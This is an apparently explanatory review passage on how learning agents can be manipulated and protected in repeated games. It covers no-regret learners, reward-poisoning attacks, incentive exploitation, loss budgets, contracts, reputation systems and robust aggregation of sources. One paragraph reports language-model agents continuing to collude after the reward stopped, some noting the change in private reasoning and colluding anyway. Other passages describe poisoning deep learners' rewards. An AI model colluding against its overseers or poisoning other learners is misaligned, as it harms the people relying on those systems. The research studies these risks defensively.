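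Swap regret detects this mistake. For each action, it compares the learner's payoff on the rounds where the learner chose that action with what a different action would have earned on those same rounds. The rounds on which the learner played Left add no swap regret, while those on which it played Right add 450.

### What a learner without swap regret prevents

Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can get at least approximately the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. If the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the planner can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

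We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the learner's action must be close to the best response to the planner's average behaviour, or the learner would have swap regret. The planner could therefore have done about as well by committing to that average behaviour from the start.

The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because such a learner also has no swap regret. It also applies in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In other games, designers can get this protection with a known method that converts a no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret. Braverman and colleagues constructed a similar remedy for their buyer. The buyer also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less to it, and this prevents the seller from earning more than the best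 fixed price would bring.

These results limit the planner's gains, but they don't by themselves limit the learner's losses. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example in which two firms use no-regret agents to decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 0.5 to make. If both owners tell their agents the true cost, each firm produces 1/6 of a unit and earns 1/36.

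Suppose one owner tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8. That agent produces more, the price falls, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's true profit rises to 1/32, while the rival's falls from 1/36 to 1/64, a loss of 44%. The first firm could have earned the same profit by committing to a high output in advance, so a rival without swap regret would have lost just as much. If both owners mislead their agents in the best way available, each earns only 1/50.

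Low swap regret also does not protect a learner against reward poisoning. The learner measures its regret using the rewards it receives, so if an attacker penalises it for harvesting, it will measure no regret for standing still. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack relies on the learner being good at following the rewards it is given.

### What the planner has to know

Finding the best plan can be very difficult even for a planner that knows everything about the learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved this for a broad class of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee, in every game, a plan that falls short of the best one by no more than a certain fixed amount per round. An earlier result covered one popular learning algorithm and planners that chose a definite action each round, while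 the new one also covers planners that randomise.

This proof does little to show that a learner is safe, because it covers only the hardest games, in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and only plans that are close to the best possible. In the small game above, the planner only had to switch rows once.

Not knowing the learner's payoffs may be a greater obstacle. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe earlier work by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, who found games in which a planner can discover its best commitment fairly quickly against no-swap-regret learners but needs exponentially many rounds against mean-based ones. Although mean-based learners are easier to exploit, their payoffs can be harder to work out because their long memory makes them slow to respond to each new test. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a planner can recover information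 about the payoffs if it makes further assumptions about how the learner learns.

A planner that can pay the learner has an easier task. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) describes a payer that sees which actions an agent chooses but not the agent's rewards. The payer tries different incentives, infers the rewards from the agent's responses, and adjusts its offers. Over time, its average shortfall relative to a payer that knew the rewards shrinks to zero. The result holds for any agent whose learning algorithm makes mistakes rarely enough, but it assumes the agent doesn't try to mislead the payer about its preferences.

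Most of these proofs cover learners that choose from a short list of actions and meet the same opponent many times. An agent in Harvest sees a vast number of situations, and its moves affect which ones come next. If the agent uses a deep network trained by policy gradient, none of these theorems establishes that its swap regret is low, so the limit on the planner's gains may not hold. The theorems also don't show that a planner could steer such an agent as precisely as it steers a learner with three actions.

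The evidence that deep learners are vulnerable is experimental. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tested attacks on several standard deep learning algorithms in simulated control tasks. The attacker did not know which algorithm the learner used or how its environment worked, but it made the agents learn policies that performed badly by corrupting the rewards on a small fraction of training steps. This is easier than making a learner adopt a chosen policy, but it is enough to cause the kind of loss that Chelărescu described.

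## What happens when agents can refuse incentives

If agents are harmed because they cannot reject incentives, the obvious fix is to let them. Chelărescu tried this in the master's thesis that followed his review. He gave LIO agents, which learn what rewards to send one another, an extra action that discards incoming rewards. This stopped the exploitation, but it also stopped the agents from cooperating.

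### Measuring exploitation

Chelărescu measured exploitation by comparing two training runs:

e = max(0, G_alone − G_social)

G_alone is what an agent earns in a given episode when both agents learn independently from the game's own rewards. G_social is what it earns at the same point in training when both use LIO, counting the incentives it receives and deducting those it sends. e is 0 if G_social is at least as large as G_alone. He calls an incentive fair if it at least makes up for what the recipient could have earned by ignoring all incentives.

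The metric can miss exploitation when independent learners do badly. In the original Escape Room, leaving through the door earns 10 points. Early in training, each independent learner sometimes got out because the other happened to be at the lever. Both learned to head for the door, which was then locked, and each lost 1 point. An agent that pulls the lever without receiving any incentive also loses 1 point, so its e would be 0, even though it could have stayed put and lost nothing.

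Chelărescu therefore cut the door reward to 1.1 points and kept the other rules the same. Independent learners now stayed at the start and scored 0, so any agent that finished below 0 with LIO counted as exploited.

With LIO, one agent learned to leave through the door and the other to pull the lever. Sending incentives reduced the first agent's points, and it then stopped sending them, but the second agent kept pulling the lever. An agent that pulls the lever without receiving incentives loses 1 point per episode, so its e is 1.

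When the agents could also reject incentives, neither ended up exploited. But neither managed to give the other a large enough incentive to pull the lever, and both settled at the start position with a return of 0. Together they gave up a gain of 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 points an episode.

### Why cooperation collapsed

When the joint gain is only 0.1, very few incentives benefit both agents. The puller needs more than 1 point to come out ahead, and the agent at the door loses out if it gives more than 1.1. Chelărescu kept Yang and colleagues' cap of 2 points on incentives, so only a twentieth of the range from 0 to 2 would benefit both agents, compared with half of it when the door's reward is 10.

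It is also unclear whether his agents could reject incentives and make a normal move in the same step. When he defines the method, he adds rejection to the list of moves, so an agent can't reject incentives and pull the lever in the same step. But in his conclusion, he describes agents as rejecting incentives alongside a normal move.

If an agent has to reject an incentive instead of making a move, rejecting is little different from standing still. With this extra option, an agent choosing at random would try the lever one time in four instead of one in three. It could never refuse an incentive for pulling the lever, because it can't pull and reject in the same turn.

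If an agent can pull the lever and reject the payment at the same time, random refusals make a bargain harder to reach. In Chelărescu's design, a sender pays for an incentive even when the recipient discards it. Suppose a learner that is still exploring accepts a share q of its payments. A payment of m is then worth only qm to the learner on average, but still costs the sender m. Since the sender can't afford more than 1.1, pulling the lever is worthwhile for the learner only if q is above 1/1.1, or about 91%.

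If the door were worth 10 points, the sender could offer 2, so the learner would need to accept only a little over half of the incentives it was offered. The same would be true in the smaller game if senders got back what recipients refused.

The learner also has little reason to refuse. LIO incentives are never negative, so discarding one can't raise the recipient's return in that step. Refusing might raise its return later by teaching the sender to offer more, but ordinary learners struggle with such delayed effects. Chelărescu suggests giving recipients a counterpart to LIO, which would decide which incentives to reject by working out how accepting them would change the recipients' own policies.

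The puller's losses came after the incentives had stopped, so it had nothing left to refuse. Refusing earlier could have protected it only by preventing the habit of pulling from forming, and without that habit the door would have stayed shut.

Some agents keep colluding out of habit even when they know the reward has ended. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), language-model agents that had started colluding for a reward continued at close to the same rate after it stopped. A notice that the reward had stopped made little difference to two of the three models. Some agents mentioned the notice in their private reasoning and colluded anyway. The agents needed the reward to start colluding, but their memory of past rounds was enough to keep them colluding.

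The narrow margin probably explains much of the collapse in the Escape Room, but the thesis's results don't show how much. LIO agents without the reject action did cooperate for the same prize, though only because one of them worked without receiving an incentive. Chelărescu did not test the reject action with a larger prize, which would have helped separate its effect from that of the narrow margin.

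A different experiment suggests that agents can be free to refuse and still cooperate. In *History Matters* (2026), two agents took turns choosing whether to help each other. Helping slightly reduced the helper's reward and greatly increased the other agent's. When the agents learned independently, both ended up refusing to help. They cooperated fully once the agent in need could offer the helper 1 point before the helper chose. The helper could turn down the offer by not helping. Because the benefit of help was so large, offering 1 point could leave both agents better off. A helper that knows about the offer before choosing can also learn to help only when there is one.

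### When the giver loses

In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans the river. Chelărescu's two LIO agents divided the work, with one cleaning and the other collecting apples. The cleaner finished with a return of about +100, while the collector sent far more in incentives than it received and finished with about −60. Independent learners earned about +5 each.

Together, the LIO agents earned 40 points instead of 10, but the collector's e was 65. The cleaner stopped cleaning whenever the collector cut its payments to get back above zero, and the agents never settled into a stable arrangement.

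LIO's settings may have caused part of the excessive giving. Yang and colleagues had set the penalty for giving close to zero in Cleanup. If Chelărescu's agents used the same setting, they learned their incentive functions with almost no penalty for giving, while he deducted every point they gave from their returns.

A reject action wouldn't have helped the collector, because the cleaner was doing well and had no reason to refuse. The collector needed a limit on what it gave. Chelărescu tested rejection only in the Escape Room, so this direct evidence comes from a single thesis and a very simple game with two agents.

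### The price of safety

The conflict between protection and cooperation also arises without incentives. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, studied agents that can harm each other only through their moves in a game. They started from the minimax value v, the highest average payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A strategy is ε-safe if, against every possible opponent,

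expected payoff ≥ v − ε

A fully safe strategy has ε = 0.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself 1 point a round by defecting. If it cooperates first, it may get 0, so a fully safe agent can't do so, even when its partner is waiting for a sign of cooperation and cooperating first would earn it more in the long run.

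Roman and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable but matters less as the game gets longer. If an agent has a small allowance ε and its partner responds to cooperation with more cooperation, the agent earns less than it would have by cooperating fully from the start, but the shortfall stops growing after a certain number of rounds. That number rises only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a much smaller allowance delays cooperation by only a few rounds.

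The delay is short because the agent can risk what it has already gained. Roman and colleagues use the term "risk capital" for the amount the agent is willing to lose, and compare cooperation to an investment whose returns the agent can reinvest.

### A loss budget, round by round

With the payoffs above, an agent gives up 1 point by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and gains 3 points if the other player cooperates. Suppose an agent has a budget of 0.1 points, so its chance of cooperating in the first round can be at most 10%. In each later round, its chance of cooperating equals its remaining budget, up to 100%. Its partner starts by defecting and then cooperates with the probability the agent used in the previous round.

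| Round | Budget at start | Agent's chance of cooperating | Partner's chance of cooperating | Expected gain over the guaranteed 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 10% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0% | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 30% | +0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% | −0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 90% | +2.7 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 100% | 100% | +2 |

Both players always cooperate from round 8 on. Until then, the budget triples every two rounds, so an agent that started with only 0.01 points would reach full cooperation just four rounds later.

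If the partner always defects, the agent loses 0.1 points in the first round and never cooperates again. A partner that waits until after round 8 to defect can take back the 3.7 points that the agent has in its budget by then, but the agent still finishes the game only 0.1 points below what it could have guaranteed.

The lever-puller in the Escape Room could use the same rule. With a budget of 1 point, it could pull the lever once without payment and would then stop. If it received 1.05 points per pull, it would gain 0.05 each time, and after 20 paid pulls it would have gained enough for one more unpaid pull. It could accept every incentive and would only need to stop pulling the lever once its losses had used up the budget. Roman and colleagues did not test their method on incentives.

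### How the budget performed in tests

Roman and colleagues' algorithm, ARCTIC, uses the budget, ε, to decide how far to trust a partner. It combines a pessimistic prediction, that the partner will do whatever hurts the agent most, with an optimistic one, that the partner will cooperate in future if the agent cooperates now. The optimistic prediction gets a weight of ε and the pessimistic one gets 1 − ε. The agent plays the best response to this mixture, then adds its expected gain over the minimax value to ε, up to a maximum of 1.

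They trained deep reinforcement learners this way and had them play 100 rounds of two games. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they divided the payoffs above by four, so two agents score 25 each if they always defect and 75 each if they always cooperate. In their Stag Hunt, the corresponding scores are 25 and 100. The trusting agent in the table uses only the optimistic prediction.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, with its own kind | Prisoner's Dilemma, with an adversary | Stag Hunt, with its own kind | Stag Hunt, with an adversary |
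|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Trusting agent | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, starting at ε = 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting at ε = 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

ARCTIC agents lost almost nothing to adversaries, even with the larger starting budget. That budget lowered their scores in those games by at most a quarter of a point, and it raised their Stag Hunt score with each other from 27.0 to 73.4. But ordinary learners, which have no protection, did much better in the Stag Hunt when they played each other. Two cautious agents can each spend most of the game waiting for the other to take a risk.

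ARCTIC also doesn't guarantee an agent a fair share. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish partner could push it into accepting much less, as long as it still got more than its minimum. By Chelărescu's metric, such an agent would be exploited if it could have earned more by learning alone. The algorithm also requires the minimax value and a way to recognise cooperation, which is harder in larger games.

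### Risking only what an agent has won

The idea of reinvesting gains, which Roman and colleagues adapted, comes from *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012). That paper studies repeated two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Exploiting an opponent here means taking advantage of its mistakes. To do so, a player has to depart from its safest strategy, which gives the opponent a chance to exploit it in turn.

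One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms lets a player risk only what it has won in expectation. It plays whichever strategy does best against its model of the opponent, among those that can't lose more than this amount. A lucky hand of cards doesn't increase this amount, because the algorithm counts expected winnings instead of actual ones.

A player that starts without a budget may never have anything to risk. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that chooses each move a third of the time averages 0 whatever its opponent does, so it can't build up a budget. Agents in a social dilemma can create gains by cooperating, but one of them has to take the first risk. This is why Roman and colleagues also tried starting their agents with a budget.

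Other work combines trust and suspicion much as ARCTIC does. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an earlier method in which a player assumes its opponent will follow a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise play as well as possible. For some values of p, the player becomes much harder to exploit and wins only slightly less against the predicted strategy.

In large games such as no-limit poker, players can't calculate the safest strategy exactly. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore measures losses from the worst result that the player's approximate strategy could produce. This baseline is lower than the safest strategy's worst result, but the player can use it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) checks each planned response against the strongest possible reply and controls how much potential loss to allow.

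All these budgets come from two-player games with strictly opposed interests. An agent in Harvest would have to estimate what it could guarantee itself even if other agents stripped the orchard, and a poor estimate would make its budget too large or too small.

### Giving more to those who help

A loss budget limits the total that an agent can lose. Agents can also be selective about whom they reward, which might have helped the apple collector in Cleanup. LASE, the reward-sharing algorithm in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, bases each neighbour's share of the giver's reward on how helpful the neighbour has just been:

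share = (Q_actual − Q_expected) / ((N − 1)(Q_best − Q_worst))

Q is the giver's estimate of its own future return. Q_actual is the value of Q given what the neighbour did, and Q_expected is the average of Q over the neighbour's possible actions, weighted by how likely the giver thought each one was. Q_best and Q_worst are the values for the neighbour's most and least helpful actions, and N is the number of agents. A neighbour that does worse than expected gets nothing.

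In a test with three scripted neighbours in Cleanup, a LASE agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only went after apples. When it trained beside three ordinary learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning.

In a group of four LASE agents, one did all the cleaning and earned nothing directly from the game, but received more gifts than the others. On a scale where 1 means equal returns, the group scored 0.802 after gifts, while agents trained to maximise the group return scored 0.496.

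Oddly, under this formula, the more the giver expected a neighbour to clean, the less reward it gives the neighbour for cleaning. Suppose there are two agents, and the neighbour's cleaning is worth 10 points to the giver while anything else is worth 0. If the giver thought there was a 20% chance that the neighbour would clean, it gives (10 − 2)/10, or 80%, of its reward for that step. If it thought the chance was 90%, it gives 10%, and if it was certain, it gives nothing.

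LASE therefore rewards pleasant surprises more than reliability. The dedicated cleaner in the group of four still received the most gifts, so this didn't stop the agents from dividing the work. But a deceiver might earn more per good deed by keeping the giver's expectations low.

LASE protects recipients no more than LIO does. They can't refuse gifts, and the share a giver gives them falls to zero if it stops finding their work useful. The researchers close by asking what would happen if agents could refuse.

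### Agreeing on the terms first

An agent that can refuse individual payments can still go unpaid if it does its work before payment is guaranteed. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents agree on payments before the game begins. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, each agent can still choose any action, but the transfers attached to that action happen automatically.

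For example, two players facing a Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5 points. With the payoffs that Christoffersen and colleagues used, the game changes as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect, no contract** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
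| **Defect, with contract** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both have reason to accept it, since without it they would both defect and score −2 each.

A contract could also have kept the bargain in Chelărescu's Escape Room from failing. If it required the agent at the door to give its partner 1.05 points for each pull of the lever, both agents would gain 0.05, and the agent at the door couldn't stop giving points once its partner had formed a habit.

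Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts of this kind lead to the highest possible group return when agents can observe the whole game, only one agent makes proposals, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. The result applies to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game.

In these equilibria, the proposer keeps the entire gain, and the other agents get exactly what they would have had without a contract. In the original Escape Room, where two agents can earn 9 points between them, the agent at the door could offer 1 point for pulling the lever and keep all 9. The puller would finish with 0, the same as if it had stayed put. It would not count as exploited under Chelărescu's metric, but few people would call the split fair.

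Letting more than one agent propose contracts could spread the gains, but Christoffersen and colleagues showed that it can lower the group return. An agent may use its own contract to secure a better fallback when another agent makes an offer. They suggest capping transfers to make outcomes fairer, though this may also reduce the group's reward.

An agent needs to know what it would earn under a contract to decide whether to accept. In Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA, agents first play under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each is worth to them. Their behaviour in the game then stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

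In tests on Harvest and Cleanup with two, four and eight agents, MOCA's group return matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much space that they hardly competed. MOCA also beat gifting, with the same exception.

In Harvest, the researchers wrote a contract that fined agents for taking apples from sparse patches, and the agents only had to settle on the size of the fine. Willis and colleagues point out that a contract covering every action in every situation would be burdensome to write. Their own scheme of fixed reward shares avoids this problem.

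Contracts also need to be enforced. DRIVE is Altmann and colleagues' scheme for exchanging reward differences between agents. They argue that an agent that dropped out by withholding its reports would lose the benefits of the exchange and gain no stable advantage. If every agent dropped out, mutual defection could return.

This looks too optimistic for two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. When both cooperate, their rewards are equal and the exchange changes nothing, so an agent loses nothing by dropping out of it. If that agent then defects, its score rises from −1 to 0 and its partner's falls to −3, until the partner learns to defect too.

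## Deciding whom to trust, and checking against outside evidence

An agent that can refuse influence still has to decide what to refuse. In his review, Chelărescu suggested that agents could reject incentives based on the giver's reputation. Other researchers have had learners compare their sources with one another or check them against outside evidence.

A learner can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a neighbour in Harvest tells it that a distant patch has no apples. If the neighbour is lying to keep the patch for itself and the learner believes it, the learner has trusted a deceiver. If the neighbour is telling the truth and the learner goes to look anyway, the learner has rejected an honest source and wasted a trip. If the neighbour looked at the wrong patch and the learner believes it, the learner has trusted an honest source that is wrong. The learner then misses out on as many apples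 as it would after a lie, but punishing the neighbour wouldn't help, and the neighbour may be right about most other things.

### Learning which neighbours to ignore

In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents can learn for themselves whom to trust. The agents, usually 9 or 16 of them, stood on a grid and had to agree on a value, either 0 or 1. The correct value was always 1, and each reliable agent started with it at least 70% of the time. At every step, each agent sent its value to its neighbours, then picked at random from its own value and those it had received. Faulty agents always sent 0.

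If the reliable agents trust everyone, a single faulty agent can eventually bring them all to 0. They can't settle on 1, because the faulty agent keeps sending 0 and sooner or later a neighbour adopts it. Once every agent holds 0, none of them will receive a 1 again.

Fung and colleagues gave each agent a yes-or-no trust score for every neighbour, and the agent ignored any neighbour it distrusted. All scores started at yes. At each step, the agent could switch one score or change none. It used Q-learning to learn which to switch, with a reward of +1 if it and its neighbours all held the correct value and −1 otherwise.

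These agents ended up with the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone. The method worked about as well on grids of up to 100 agents and also helped when faulty agents sent 0 or 1 at random.

Some of this protection came from rejecting honest sources. Reliable agents often distrusted each other and kept their own values. That is reasonable in this task, because most agents start with the right value and can do well without listening to anyone. It would hurt their performance much more if each agent held only part of the answer.

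The agents also had a training reward that depended on the correct value, so at every step they could learn whether listening had helped. A learner in Harvest would lack this feedback.

A trained agent would also have no way to notice if a neighbour behaved well throughout training and then began sending 0. An agent decided which scores to switch by looking only at its current scores, not at the messages it had just received. The faulty agents stayed in the same places throughout each run, so an agent learned to cut off particular neighbours. Fung and colleagues did not test neighbours that became faulty after training.

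### Good behaviour until the stakes are high

Reputation systems keep updating their scores, so they can respond when a source changes. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes how a seller can still exploit them by being honest in many small sales and cheating in a few large ones. Chelărescu raises the same worry about learning agents, where a malevolent agent could pretend to cooperate until the learner trusts it and then do more damage than it could have at the start.

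Suppose a source gives a learner good advice 99 times, worth 1 point each time, and then tells one lie that makes the learner lose 200 points. The source has been honest in 99% of its dealings, but the learner is 101 points worse off than if it had never listened.

As a remedy, *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends giving more weight to recent or important dealings. If dealings are weighted by value, the source's score after the lie is 99/299, or 33%. That score would protect the learner next time, but the learner has already lost the 200 points.

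Weighting recent dealings works in a similar way. Suppose each new score is 90% of the old score, plus 10 percentage points if the latest dealing was honest. A source with a perfect score then falls below 50% after 7 lies in a row. Under a simple average, a source with 99 honest dealings would need 100 lies to fall that far. But recent honest dealings also raise the score quickly, so after those 7 lies the source needs only 16 honest dealings to get back above 90%. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) warns that agents that are honest most of the time and misbehave occasionally are hard to detect promptly.

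Limiting the stakes can prevent the loss. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) says that Trunits, a model that limits the value of a transaction, solves the problem of sellers who cheat only in large sales. A learner could adapt the idea by never risking more on a source's word than it has gained from that source. In the example, it would risk at most 99 points on the final decision, so the lie would only bring it back to zero. This is the loss budget from the previous section, kept separately for each source.

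The limit prevents the learner from acting on honest advice about a large decision from a source it has just met. The learner also needs to give every newcomer a small allowance, or no source could begin to earn trust. A deceiver that can take on new identities could then collect the allowance repeatedly.

Choosing a starting score for newcomers is difficult in any reputation system. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* notes that an arbitrary score can give malicious newcomers too much trust or treat honest ones as threats.

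Reputation may still work well against an agent that has to keep participating. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated supply chain participants that behaved honestly for 500,000 transactions and maliciously for the next 500,000. Its reputation system eventually recovered, and the participants gained no long-term advantage from the switch. Losing that advantage matters little to an agent that needs only one large lie and can then leave.

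### Taking the middle of several reports

A learner with several sources can compare their reports before any source has built up a record. Simple averaging is a poor way to do this. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved that when team members keep averaging their estimates of how well the team is doing, one agent that never averages can make all the others pursue its own goal.

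Suppose four agents estimate that a plan is worth 6 points, and a fifth always reports 1. If the four adopt the average of all five reports each round, their estimate falls to 5 in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 3.56 in the third. It keeps moving towards 1 because the fifth agent never changes its report. The agents in Figura and colleagues' proof also learn from their own rewards, but this isn't enough to stop the drift.

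The median, or middle report, is harder to move. Suppose five sources estimate how many apples a patch will yield. The true figure is 6, and any source that lies reports 0 to keep the learner away.

| Liars | Reports | Average | Average without the highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0, 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 5.6, 5.8, 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
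| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 5.6, 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0 |

As long as most sources are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, though liars can still move it within that range. With two liars, it falls to 5.6, low enough that the learner would go elsewhere if another patch were certain to yield 5.7. Three liars can set the median to any value they choose.

Small shifts like this matter more when agents share long lists of numbers, such as the parameters of their value estimates. If the learner drops extreme values for each number separately, a liar can still shift every number while staying within the honest range, and the errors may add up. In the method from *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021), each agent therefore first reduces a neighbour's list to a single number, an estimate of that neighbour's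 current prediction error. The agent then discards the H highest and H lowest of these estimates and averages the rest.

They proved that honest agents using the linear version of this method end up close to a policy that is locally best for their average return. The proof requires that no honest agent has more than H dishonest neighbours, that the network is well enough connected, and that the dishonest agents eventually stop changing their policies. The guarantee covers false reports, but the method can't undo what dishonest agents do in the environment.

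All these rules treat unusual reports as suspicious. If only one source has visited a patch since its apples grew back, taking the median discards the only correct report. The rules also don't protect against honest sources that make the same mistake, like the people who followed one another to the worse orchard.

### When most evaluators mislead

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that receives only the scores a group of evaluators give its actions, never its true reward. In the main tests, 80% of the evaluators were biased.

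In one test, the learner moved around a 10 × 10 grid. It gained 20 points for reaching the goal, lost 50 for stepping in lava, and lost 0.1 for stepping on a square with candy. The biased evaluators scored the candy at +10 and the lava at only −1. A learner that used the average score went for the candy, and so did one that used the median, because the biased evaluators were the majority.

Ghasemi and Crowley's method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), judges the evaluators against a few fixed rules. Here the rule is that lava costs 50 points. When the learner steps in lava, it sometimes compares each evaluator's score y with the rule's score z and changes the weight w it gives that evaluator:

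w ← w × exp(−η|y − z|)

The learner then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the evaluators' scores as its reward. The rate η sets how much an error reduces an evaluator's weight. With η = 0.1, a biased evaluator's error of 49 points multiplies its weight by exp(−4.9), or about 0.007. Ignoring noise, a single check reduces the biased evaluators' combined weight from 80% to about 3%.

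With this method, the learner stopped pursuing the candy and learned a safe route. The method also worked for a simulated hopping robot that 80% of evaluators penalised for moving forward. A standard learner stood still, while one using ESA hopped about as well as a robot trained on the true reward.

A simpler test, with ten actions to choose from, showed when methods based on agreement stop working. One such method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each source's reliability from how well it agrees with the others. It did very well when 20% of evaluators were biased, began to make mistakes at 40%, and failed at 60%. ESA kept working as long as some evaluators were honest. When all of them were biased, it did no better than the baseline because it had no honest scores to use.

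The lava test was easy for ESA because the same evaluators lied about both the lava and the candy. If they had told the truth about the lava and lied only about the candy, they would have passed every check and kept 80% of the weight. The average score for candy would then have been 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 7.98, and the learner would have gone back to the candy.

Ghasemi and Crowley proved that an adversary can keep its influence only if its average bias is no more than twice the noise in the checks. But the proof assumes that the checks give an unbiased estimate of the whole reward. A rule that covers only lava doesn't meet this assumption, because it gives no information about the reward for candy.

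The rule can also penalise honest evaluators. An honest evaluator that mistakenly underestimates the danger of lava loses as much weight as one that lies about it, even if the honest evaluator knows more than anyone else about the route to the goal.

### Sources that are honest only some of the time

In a second paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026), Ghasemi and Crowley studied evaluators that are honest in some situations and biased in others. A single trust score doesn't suit such an evaluator, because an average over all situations can be high even if the evaluator misleads the learner whenever it matters.

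They argue that no way of combining evaluators' scores can solve this problem. Their proof compares two cases that are meant to give the learner the same scores but require different actions. As printed, the scores differ, because in one case the dishonest evaluators give the true scores and everyone agrees. But a smaller example supports the conclusion.

Suppose five evaluators have always been right about an orchard in normal weather. In a drought, the learner has to choose between patches A and B. Two evaluators favour A, two favour B, and the fifth praises both. Either pair could be the honest one, and the scores would be the same in both cases. If the right patch is worth 1 point more than the wrong one, a learner that chooses A with probability q loses an average of 1 − q points per round if A is right and q if B is right. At least one of these losses is half a point or more, no matter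 how long the learner watches or how it combines the scores.

The learner needs outside evidence, which Ghasemi and Crowley supply through random audits. In each round, the learner finds out with probability p whether the action it just took was good. It uses these audits to learn in which situations each evaluator is reliable, then weights that evaluator's scores accordingly.

Their main result limits the learner's regret, which here means the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action:

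regret ≤ Õ(√(T·D/p)) + Õ(d√T) + εT

T is the number of rounds, and Õ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. The three terms represent different costs:

- **√(T·D/p)** is the cost of trusting evaluators in the wrong situations. D measures how complicated the boundary is between the situations in which an evaluator is honest and those in which it isn't. After t rounds, the learner has had about pt audits, and its rate of misjudging evaluators shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pt). Adding this up over all rounds gives the square root. Four times as many audits would halve this term.
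- **d√T** is the ordinary cost of learning which actions are best, where d is the number of features that describe a situation. The learner would pay this even if every evaluator were honest.
- **εT** comes from evaluators that are slightly biased. The learner counts an evaluator as trustworthy if its bias is at most ε. If ε is 0.01, this can cost up to 100 points over 10,000 rounds, and more audits don't reduce it.

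The first two terms grow more slowly than T, so the average loss they add per round shrinks to zero. The guarantee assumes that audits are better than chance at showing whether an evaluator is reliable. It doesn't cover adversaries that corrupt the audits.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method with ten simulated evaluators. Two were honest, five gave every action a score near 1, and three told the truth in half of all situations and reversed the scores in the other half. When those three are lying and an action's true reward is R, the ten scores average

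(2R + 3(1 − R) + 5) / 10 = (8 − R) / 10

so the better an action is, the worse it looks. A learner that used the average kept losing reward at a steady rate, and one that used the median did even worse. With audits, the learner eventually almost stopped making mistakes. Audits in about 5% of rounds were enough, and more brought little further benefit. Below about 1%, the learner never worked out whom to trust.

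The analysis also shows that two of the three errors do very different amounts of harm. If the learner keeps trusting a deceiver, its estimates stay wrong and it loses reward in every round. If it rejects honest evaluators, its estimates are still right on average, but it learns more slowly because it has less feedback. Keeping only a quarter of the honest feedback roughly doubles the regret from learning. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that learners should be cautious about whom they trust.

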